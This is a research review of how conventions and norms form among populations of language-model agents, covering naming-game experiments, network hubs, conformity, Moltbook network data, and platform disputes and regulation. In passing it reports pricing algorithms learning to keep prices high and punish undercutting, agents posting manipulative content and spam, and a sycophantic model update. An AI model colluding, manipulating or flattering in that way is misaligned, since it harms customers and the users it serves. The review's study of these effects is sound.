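Most of the evidence comes from the naming game, in which agents interact in pairs to try to agree on a name for something. *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* (Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2006) uses a very simple version. Each agent keeps a list of the names it knows. A speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't know the name, it adds the name to its list. If it does, both agents delete every other name.

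Suppose Anna's assistant knows only the word "terrace" for a restaurant's outdoor tables, while Ben's knows both "terrace" and "patio". Ben's assistant speaks first and happens to say "patio". Anna's adds the new word, so both now know both. Then Anna's assistant says "terrace". Ben's recognises it, and both delete "patio". If Anna's assistant had said "patio" instead, they would have agreed on "patio".

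Language-model versions usually drop the lists. Two agents choose a name from a fixed set at the same time, and each gains 100 points if the names match or loses 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its own recent games. Agents are rewarded for matching their current partner, but not for agreement across the population.

### Conventions that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this game in groups of 24 agents that chose among ten letters and remembered their last five games. Partners met at random, so there was no network structure. Shared conventions emerged with all four models tested. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached them within 15 rounds, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

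Some letters won far more often than chance would allow, even with models that showed no preference when tested alone. In a game with only two letters, Q and M, the cause was how agents responded to two mismatches in a row. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, but by its third game it chose M 56.3% of the time. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a first mismatch. After a second mismatch, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small lead, which grew because agents that chose M matched more often.

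Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen a model's preference, create one or override it, and that the size of the group matters. A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would therefore not learn which convention a group would adopt. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, describe a later version of that work, in which all populations above a certain size that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A convention that seems to arise by chance in a pilot with 20 agents could thus be almost certain in a deployment with 20,000.

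Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily conventions can be overturned. Once a group had agreed on one letter, they added committed agents that always played the other. With Llama 3, one committed agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, committed agents had to make up 67% of the group to overturn the stronger one. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

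### Sixteen agents with three links each

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the game on eight networks of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each linked to exactly three others. Four of the networks, which they call decentralised, had short paths between agents and little clustering. The four they call centralised had longer paths, with tight groups connected through a few agents. In each round, one randomly chosen pair of linked agents played, choosing among ten letters. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 games, depending on the run. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each.

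At every memory length, more conventions survived on the centralised networks. Longer memory also left more conventions alive on both kinds of network. The effect on speed was less simple:

| | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to settle, memory of 2 games | 419 | 926 |
| Rounds to settle, memory of 10 games | 615 | 190 |
| Final matching rate, memory of 2 games | 99.6% | 94.2% |
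| Final matching rate, memory of 5 games | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Final matching rate, memory of 10 games | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted a run as settled once the number of conventions in use stayed close to its final level, even if that level was more than one. The centralised networks took 190 rounds, or about 24 games per agent, to become stuck with several conventions.

The matching rates do not show this split, so someone who monitored only how often pairs of agents succeeded would see little wrong. For example, a network of 16 agents with three links each has 24 links. Suppose it consists of two groups of eight, joined by two links, and each group uses its own letter. Agents would then match on 22 of the 24 links, or 92% of the time.

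Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that memory has opposite effects in the two kinds of network because agents have different things to remember. In a tight group, an agent repeatedly meets partners who also meet each other, so ten remembered games give clear evidence for the local letter, while two can easily include a misleading one. In a decentralised network, letters from different parts of the network conflict at first, and an agent with a long memory continues to take the outdated ones into account.

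Agents between groups matched their partners least often. An agent's betweenness is the share of the shortest paths in its network that pass through it. Agents whose share was 0.1 above their network's average matched roughly 5 to 7 percentage points less often. This gap appeared in all eight networks and was larger when agents had longer memories. Agents whose neighbours were linked to one another matched more often than their peers.

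The study also compared two rules the agents might have been following. Under fictitious play, an agent chooses the letter it expects from its partner, based on recent partners' choices. Under reinforcement learning, it chooses the letter that has earned it the most. Suppose an agent played M twice and both partners played Q. Under fictitious play, it would choose Q next. Under reinforcement learning, it would have a reason to avoid M but no reason to prefer Q to the other eight letters it hadn't tried. Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length, most clearly at the shortest, though the two rules often led to the same choice.

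This fits the earlier evidence that agents respond to what their partners do. It doesn't test whether they would copy a higher-scoring neighbour, because no agent could see another's score. The agents also had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers gave 240 of the decisions to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, they picked the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time, so the behaviour was not unique to Gemini. The researchers did not rerun whole populations on the other models.

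The main limitation for the question of hubs is that every agent had three links, so none was a hub. "Centralised" meant groups joined by bridges. The result could apply to several companies whose agents mostly deal with colleagues and reach outsiders through a few gateway agents, but it provides little evidence about a network in which one agent deals with everybody.

### Networks with busy hubs

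Dall'Asta and colleagues had already tested simple agents on Barabási–Albert networks of up to 50,000 agents, in which a few hubs have many connections. The agents always agreed on one name, just as they did on random networks without large hubs, and agreement took about the same time on both. With ten times as many agents, each agent needed about two and a half times as many interactions.

The hubs helped by collecting names from different parts of the network and passing them on. They did this better as speakers than as hearers. When the simulation chose the hearer at random and then one of its neighbours as speaker, hubs spoke more often and agreement came sooner. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010) also describes faster agreement when hubs speak most often, though with slightly longer lists of names.

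Separation between groups kept several names in use. Dall'Asta and colleagues built a network of 100 groups, linking all members within each group but joining the groups only by single links. Each group soon settled on its own name, and the 100 names coexisted for a long time, especially in larger populations. Clustering also delayed agreement on networks with hubs, because links inside a group don't carry names between groups. Agreement was especially slow on networks built from units nested within larger units, even though some of these had hubs and short paths. The bridges and tight groups found in both studies therefore probably produced the surviving conventions in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment. Their runs stopped after about 200 games per agent, so it is unclear whether those conventions would eventually have merged.

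Passaro and colleagues tested simulated language-model agents on networks with and without hubs. The agents chose between two words, such as "young" and "old". In 42 of the 44 combinations of four models and 11 word pairs, every run ended in agreement on every network. For three of the models, agreement came fastest when everyone could meet everyone, then on the scale-free network, which has hubs, and slowest when each agent had four links. However, the scale-free network had more than twice as many links as the slowest one, and adding links to the slowest one also made agreement much faster. The scale-free network's speed may therefore owe more to its number of links than to its hubs.

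The remaining two combinations, both with Llama 3.1, are harder to reconcile with the idea that hubs unify. For "young" and "old", agents on the scale-free network agreed in only 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and in no runs with more agents. Fully connected populations of these sizes never agreed. But on the two networks whose links were spread most evenly, every run ended in agreement. This advantage disappeared when agents got new neighbours before every game, so it depended on keeping the same few partners. For "more" and "less", almost no run on any network ended in agreement.

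Hubs also learned slowly for the number of games they played. The best-connected agents, with 55 links on average, typically reached a given matching rate in about two-thirds of the time the least connected ones took, but by then they had played about eight times as many games. Early on, a hub meets many neighbours with conflicting habits, much like the bridging agents in the smaller experiment.

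A star is an extreme case. Two groups of leaves could hardly keep separate conventions for long, because both would have to match the same hub. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) analyses a related model in which agents repeatedly average their opinions with those of their neighbours. On a star, everyone converges quickly on one opinion. The hub's initial opinion has the weight

(1 − α_l)/(2 − α_l − α_c)

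in the result, where α_c and α_l are the weights that the hub and the leaves give to their own views. If these are equal, the hub counts for half and all the leaves together for the other half, whether there are ten or a thousand. If the hub gives its own view a weight of 0.9 and the leaves give theirs 0.5, the hub counts for 83%. A star therefore brings uniformity in this model, but the shared opinion is largely the hub's. The paper acknowledges that fixed weights leave out persuasion and verbosity, which can matter when language models talk.

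Language models may also fail to reach an agreement that simpler agents would eventually reach. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which all had to give the same answer after exchanging a limited number of messages. Only fully connected groups did so consistently, while those on scale-free, small-world and hierarchical networks did not. Similarly, Passaro and colleagues report that human participants in the experiment behind *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) reached a single convention when anyone could meet anyone, but not on a ring-like lattice or a random network with four links per person.

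Networks with hubs also differ in how easily a convention falls. Committed agents are most effective on the hubs, as an earlier section described. When Passaro and colleagues placed them at random, these were the median shares needed to overturn the stronger convention:

| | Four links each | Scale-free | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 21% | 29% |
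| QwQ-32B | 42% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 26% | 24% |

No network was the most robust for every model. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of network.

### Agreeing on something bad

In the naming game any name is as good as another, so only agreement matters. In other settings, agents can agree on something harmful. Anagnou and Salge cite simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. Customers would have had to pay more as a result. The prices the algorithms settled on varied between identical runs, as one would expect of a norm. Punishment of this kind can stabilise almost any behaviour, including harmful behaviour.

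Uniform behaviour may not reflect a shared view of what agents ought to do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had groups of small language models play a public goods game. They privately asked each agent what others typically contributed and what one should contribute. The answers to both questions grew more alike over 20 rounds, but agents always agreed more closely about what was typical than about what was right, and their agreement on what was right lagged behind their behaviour.

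A population can also hold on to a position that its members would not choose from a neutral start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the current opinions of everyone else in their group and asked them to pick one of two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the probability of choosing position A closely followed

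P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Here m is the lead of A over B as a share of the group, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias towards A.

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, each agent picks A about 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if more than about 60% of the agents start with B, conformity outweighs the bias and the group settles on B, with about 97% of agents choosing it. With β still at 2, the group cannot remain stuck on B if the bias is strong enough that agents pick A more than about 74% of the time when opinion is evenly divided.

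With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. Groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved to the first, but when 90% started with the second, nearly all stayed with it. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always returned to renewables. De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned", meaning that it holds the opposite position to the one it would reach from an even start. The term describes a departure from the model's default leaning, which need not be the better position.

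Even a temporary minority could leave a group stuck. On gender, the researchers added 35 agents to a group of 50. The added agents always chose the second position, and the group stayed where they had pushed it after they were removed. On energy, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect. These groups had no hubs, since every agent saw every other agent's opinion. A platform that shows all its users' agents the most popular choice could create similar conditions, even if the agents never interact with one another.

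How to undo a bad convention depends on what sustains it. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier rounds to clear, and the convention persisted because they could see the majority. Hiding the majority from them, or adding enough agents committed to an alternative, would be more promising. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' game, each agent's record of past matches sustained the convention, so clearing those records would free the agents from it. But if the model's agents tend towards the bad convention anyway, they would probably return to it, and the developer would have to change the model or its instructions.

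## Whether networks of deployed agents have hubs

Researchers designed most of the networks in the experiments and simulations described so far. The best evidence on the networks that deployed agents form comes from Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta later acquired it, according to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026).

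*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent takes part in the forum Moltbook. The agent's owner runs it on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks on the owner's computer. The owner also installs a file of instructions from Moltbook. At regular intervals, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. Studies of the forum usually draw a link from each agent that comments to the agent it comments on. In this section, a hub is an agent with many such links.

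### A few very busy agents

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, collected 1.54 million comments and counted 39,924 users. The average user received comments from 14.4 different users, but the median was 6 and the maximum was 1,031. The number of comments each user wrote was even more unequal. The median user wrote one, while a single account wrote more than 120,000, or about 8% of the total. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found similarly unequal activity in a larger dataset of about 185,000 active agents and 19 million comments.

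A power law fits these numbers imperfectly. Sodano and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.53 for the number of commenters per user, below the usual range of 2 to 3, and concluded that the network is not strictly scale-free. *MoltGraph* (2026), which followed 11,874 agents for 30 days, also cautions against claiming a pure power law. This matters little for the argument about hubs, which only requires that a few agents have far more links than the rest.

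Sodano and colleagues also removed agents from the network and measured how much of its largest connected group remained:

| Agents removed | At random | Most commented-on first | Most active commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing 20% of agents at random cut off hardly any others, but removing the most active 1% of commenters, about 400 accounts, cut off roughly 9,600 others. Many of these were presumably connected to the rest only by a comment from one of the 400.

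The accounts that connect the network may still have little influence. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, ranked agents separately by how actively they commented on others and by how much attention they drew from active commenters. The top 20 on each list had no agent in common. One of the most popular agents, Senator_Tommy, received comments from 288 agents and commented on 12. In the simulations, all of a hub's neighbours can copy it, but the busiest commenters on Moltbook wrote to many agents that may never have read the comments, because until March the checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts.

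### Whom the hubs deal with

In the simulations that favour hubs, a defecting hub needs cooperating hubs among its neighbours to recover. Moltbook's hubs, however, dealt mostly with poorly connected agents. The usual measure of this pattern is assortativity, the correlation between the numbers of links at the two ends of each link, which is negative when hubs tend to link to agents with few links. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found an assortativity of −0.21 for the forum's first three and a half days. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found −0.19 in data that ran to 4 February.

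Some of this is unavoidable, since an agent with a thousand links does not have a thousand other hubs to link to. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, compared the real network with versions in which they randomly rewired the links but kept each agent's number of links. The real network had the more negative value, so its hubs linked to one another less often than chance would explain. That is a poor sign for cooperation, because Poncela and colleagues found that even hubs linked to one another at chance levels supported less cooperation than those in Barabási–Albert networks.

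But Moltbook also had a tightly connected centre. Sodano and colleagues found a core of 343 agents, 0.9% of the network, each with at least 102 links to other members of the core. Li and colleagues interpret their negative correlation as evidence against a closely linked elite, but they also found a core of 140 agents, each with at least 49 links to other members. A network can have both a negative correlation and such a core. A hub with 1,000 links might have 100 to other hubs and 900 to minor agents, and the 900 would make the correlation negative.

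If payoffs add up across links, the 100 hubs could be enough to protect cooperation. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, a core member with 102 cooperating neighbours would earn 102. A defector beside it would have to exploit more than 68 cooperators to earn more, and few agents on Moltbook had that many contacts. If agents instead compared earnings per link, the 900 minor agents would matter far more than the 100 hubs. The negative correlation therefore makes it less likely that hubs would protect cooperation here, but does not rule it out. These links are only comments, and no study has measured payoffs on them.

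### Where the measurements disagree

Studies of Moltbook give very different figures for reciprocity, the share of links that run in both directions, and for clustering:

| | Data | Reciprocity | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 20% | 0.47 |
| Li and colleagues | To 4 February | 13% | 0.54 |
| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | 1% | – |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | First 40 days | 3% | – |
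| *MoltGraph* | 30 days | – | 0.61–0.75 |
| Ting and colleagues | 3,050 posts | – | 0.11 |

Differences in method probably explain much of this. Price and colleagues counted at most 100 comments per post, and only those made directly on the post, so they missed posters' replies to commenters. Holtz included such replies, as did Li and colleagues. Even the highest figure is low by human standards. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite reciprocity of 22% for follower links on Twitter and 30% to 60% for interactions on Reddit.

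The low clustering that Ting and colleagues found may come from their small sample, whose averages imply a network of fewer than 400 agents. A random sample of half the links would include a quarter of the pairs of links that meet at an agent but only an eighth of the triangles, so measured clustering would be half its true value.

High average clustering can also hide low clustering around hubs. Holtz's average of 0.47 gives every agent equal weight, and an agent with only two neighbours scores 1 if they are linked to each other. When Holtz counted all pairs of neighbours together, clustering was only 0.043. Hubs dominate that calculation because an agent with 1,000 neighbours contributes 499,500 pairs. So agents with few neighbours often sat in small, tight groups, while a hub's neighbours seldom dealt with one another. The network around a hub looked much like a star, without the clustering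 that helps leaves keep cooperating.

Upvotes are a less reliable guide to who the hubs are. Price and colleagues found that the top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes, compared with 43.5% in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. The highest total for one post was 886,840 in the first dataset but 7,858 in the second, even though the second covers every day in the first. Either the crawlers recorded votes at different times or the platform changed the totals.

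It is also unclear whether any agent stayed a hub for long. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that influence was transient and no agent remained dominant. Li and colleagues and Price and colleagues both ranked an agent called eudaemon_0 as the most influential, but both rankings cover the forum's opening days. Most agents did not stay long enough to build a reputation. Price and colleagues found a median of two and a half minutes between an account's first and last recorded action. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% of the agents with at least five actions had stopped acting more than two days before the 40-day period ended.

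### Whether agents respond to one another

A norm can spread through a network only if agents react to each other, and on Moltbook they did so less than the number of comments suggests. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, nobody replied to a comment. In 91.4%, the agent that wrote the post never joined in. A language model trained to recognise arguments classified 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative connection to the posts they answered, and only 0.01% as disagreeing with them. The model was trained on human debates, so it may miss some of the ways agents disagree.

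*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports more hopeful results. Manik and Wang searched 39,026 posts for words that urge action, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found them in 18.4%. Comments on these posts were more likely than those on other posts to contain warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Manik and Wang regard this as an early form of norm enforcement, although agents endorsed posts more often than they cautioned against them.

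Manik and Wang's word lists are crude. A post that recommends a book with the words "you must read this" would count as urging action, and a comment agreeing with a post that some practice is "risky" could count as a warning against the post. They also had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. Even real warnings would not show that a norm had formed, because developers train language models to caution against dangerous commands, and an agent might give the same warning to anybody. It would be better evidence if agents posted fewer risky instructions after seeing others warned.

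Zerhoudi and colleagues found no sign that agents enforced norms. Of 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 received a downvote. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. These results are compatible with Manik and Wang's if agents sometimes write warnings but almost never impose penalties.

Much of the repetition may not have been imitation. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates, several of them cryptocurrency advertisements, made up 16.1% of all messages. Agents that imitated one another would probably also post altered versions of what they read, but only 0.2% of sampled pairs of distinct messages shared more than half their words. The duplicates could come from many accounts running the same script.

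Evidence on whether agents learn from approval is mixed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that neither feedback nor interaction changed how agents behaved, whereas *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents shifted towards the kinds of content that attracted upvotes. If agents do shift in this way, they are doing something close to copying success, and popular agents could influence many others, though the content that wins upvotes need not help anyone.

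### Following the checklist

Agents seem to have responded more to the platform than to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare behaviour before and after several changes. When the platform limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of actions they took on their first day fell from 33 to 4. This drop is weak evidence about norms, because a platform can enforce a limit directly.

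A new checklist around 1 March is a better test, because it relied on instructions. It included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell from about 34,000 to 18,000. But posting had more than doubled the week before, after another change to the instructions, so part of the drop may have been that surge fading. The new checklist also made replying to comments on their own posts the agents' top priority, yet over the next four days they took part in the threads under their posts no more often than before.

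The clearest habit agents shared was posting in a community called "general". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that it held 63.4% of all posts, many of them automated cryptocurrency spam. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that Moltbook's largest community was about ten times as active as its second largest. On Reddit, a gap that large appears only between the largest community and the tenth largest. Every example of how to post in Moltbook's instruction files used "general", so thousands of agents may have picked up this habit from the platform rather than from one another.

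### People and scripts behind the accounts

The agents' owners also partly shape behaviour on Moltbook. Hou and Ji call the forum a hybrid of people and AI because people write the agents' prompts and set their goals. People may also have operated some accounts directly. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report on a security flaw, which also implied that Moltbook had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person was operating an account.

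*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to try to separate what agents do on their own from what people prompt them to do. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any time. *MoltNet* (2026) summarises the result as showing that people started many of the forum's viral phenomena. A behaviour that seemed to spread from a popular agent may therefore have started with its owner, or with several owners who had read the same news.

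Timing cannot settle every case. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active accounts and found irregular rhythms in 99, which they attribute to scripts posting in bursts. The busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for an agent to read a post and consider a reply.

A busy script that ignores its neighbours is in effect a committed agent on a hub. A few such scripts could have steered other agents on Moltbook if those agents adapted to what they read; otherwise, the scripts only produced noise. Either way, the hubs would not have learned cooperation from their neighbours.

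### Networks that agents choose

Moltbook's feed may determine which agents become hubs, since agents comment on what it shows them. Early activity on the platform is also consistent with popular agents attracting still more attention, similar to the process that creates hubs in Barabási–Albert networks. Price and colleagues found that the earliest quarter of agents to post had a median of 21 upvotes, while the latest quarter had a median of 1. But the earliest agents also had more days to collect votes, and may have had more skilled owners.

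Hilbert's *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks* describes an experiment without a feed, in which language-model agents with assigned social characteristics chose their own contacts. They tended to choose agents similar to themselves, but some groups attracted more links than they sent out. For example, agents without a university education chose university-educated agents more often than the reverse. Links therefore gathered around certain kinds of agent, though not necessarily around a few individuals. ChatGPT agents formed the networks most strongly based on similarity, Gemini agents formed the most fragmented ones, and Claude and Llama agents fell in between. Such groups are more like the clusters that preserved separate conventions in the naming game than like a star network.

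Nobody seems to have published a comparable map of agents that buy, sell or bargain. Few of the products in the agent index support a protocol for dealing directly with other agents, so there may not be much to map yet. Links would also form differently in such a network. Agents can comment on Moltbook with almost no effort and no commitment, whereas a retailer's purchasing agent would probably start with the suppliers its firm already has. Whether that agent became a hub would then depend more on the size of the firm's business than on the agent's choices.

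## Market concentration and the regulation of AI hubs

However many trading partners an agent has, it needs a model to run on and usually a platform where it can meet other agents. A few firms supply much of both. In this section, a hub is a shared model or a platform, and the main question is how much control its owner has over the behaviour of other people's agents.

### How concentrated the supply is

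Nearly all the products in the index by Staufer and colleagues rely on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But an agent with ten million users counts the same in the index as one with a thousand, so the index cannot show how use is divided among the three companies. Each company's share would also depend on whether it was measured by users, revenue or text processed, because a coding agent processes far more text per user than one that books restaurant tables.

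The most useful figure for studying how norms spread would be how often two interacting agents run on the same provider's models. If agents meet at random, this is the sum of the squares of the providers' shares, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Three providers with equal shares give 3 × (1/3)², or 33%, while three with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 46%.

### Amazon's rules for visiting agents

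The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected that the Assistant shopped without identifying itself. Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a district court barred Perplexity from letting its users' agents act on the site while the case continued.

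On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted that ban. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the Act punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. The judges regarded the Assistant as a tool, and therefore the user as the person accessing Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), this view was based on the fact that the user's own browser sent the requests and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

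The judges' narrow ruling did not address whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract law. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Muse, an assistant that Meta had just launched. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, while Meta maintained that the agent could not see passwords or payment methods. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something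 inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The August ruling depended on what those servers did, so proof of a contradiction might weaken it. The case was still open in late September. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

In a notice to sellers, Amazon says AI agents must identify themselves as automated, follow its Agent Policy and stop using the site if Amazon asks. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* records a similar disclosure rule in Amazon's terms for customers. The disclosure and departure rules govern access to the site and don't specify how an agent should treat sellers or other shoppers' agents. But Amazon could use its power to refuse access to enforce almost any norm. In the graph models, a supplier that a hub has cheated can only stop cooperating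 on its own link, whereas an agent that Amazon shuts out loses access to every seller on the site at once.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Until October 2025, any company could offer a general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through its interface for businesses. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* describes how people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller services such as Luzia and Poke there. On 15 October, Meta announced a ban on such assistants, which left Meta AI as the only one available. The European Union's competition regulator opened an investigation in December. In March 2026, Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee, but the regulator considered the fee equivalent to a ban.

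According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to have dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023 and to be abusing that position. On 9 June 2026 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms. Meta could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it did not comply.

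Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that the provisional order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation. Meta promised to appeal, arguing that some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. In its full decision, published later, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified shutting them out, and that the fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera (2026), the competition commissioner, hopes to settle the case before June 2029.

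The assistants in this case talk mainly to people, but the dispute still matters for agents because a platform that admits only its owner's assistant combines two kinds of hub that are otherwise separate, the platform and the assistant provider. Everyone who uses an assistant on WhatsApp would then use one from the same company, however many providers competed elsewhere.

### The case for a few large firms

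Supervising a handful of companies is easier than supervising hundreds, so recent American state laws focus on the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same revenue threshold for its heaviest duties and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

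Laws with these thresholds cover most agents only while the market stays concentrated. If the same agents ran on the models of a hundred small developers, each with revenue below $500 million, the New York law would cover none of them. A policy of encouraging more providers would therefore need different thresholds to avoid reducing supervision.

Two of the largest developers have also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.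 Through such arrangements, a few dozen people could examine the models behind a large share of the world's agents, which would be impossible if the market were split among many developers.

However, an evaluator inside one company mostly sees that company's models, while norms form among agents from several companies with different instructions and memories. Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they do together, as in the server experiment. An audit would need to test populations of agents, preferably mixed ones. The state laws apply to model developers, so they also don't cover the rules a marketplace sets for visiting agents, unless the marketplace's owner is a large developer.

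The other advantage of concentration is speed. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update about a day after deciding to act, and Amazon began turning Muse away within a weekend of customers starting to use it for shopping. No norm in the graph simulations spreads that fast. But speed helps only after somebody has noticed the problem, and an owner who acts quickly can still be wrong or self-interested.

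### Whose norm it is

Large firms' views on whether an agent needs permission seem to depend on whose platform it is entering. Meta sent Muse into Amazon's store and declined to withdraw it when asked, but kept other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Yet Amazon also runs Amzn-User, a program that fetches web pages to answer customers' questions to its assistant, Alexa. Amazon warns that this program may not obey every instruction in robots.txt, the file in which website owners tell automated visitors what to avoid. Its reason, that a user may have prompted the visit, is close to Perplexity's argument.

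The comparisons are not exact. Amzn-User identifies itself by name, as Amazon asks of others, and reading a page is less intrusive than buying something through a customer's account. WhatsApp's business interface works under a contract with Meta, whereas Muse used Amazon customers' accounts. Still, each company has favoured the rule that suits its business, and Amazon and Meta also offer their own assistants. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the dispute in a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer.

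A rule that a platform adopts out of self-interest can still be a good one. Agents that identify themselves are easier to hold to their agreements, no matter who requires the identification or why. A marketplace also loses business if dishonest agents drive its sellers away, so it shares many of their interests. Where their interests differ, courts and regulators can step in, as they did in both disputes, but they act much more slowly than platforms do. Almost eight months passed between Meta's announcement of the ban and the order to lift it.

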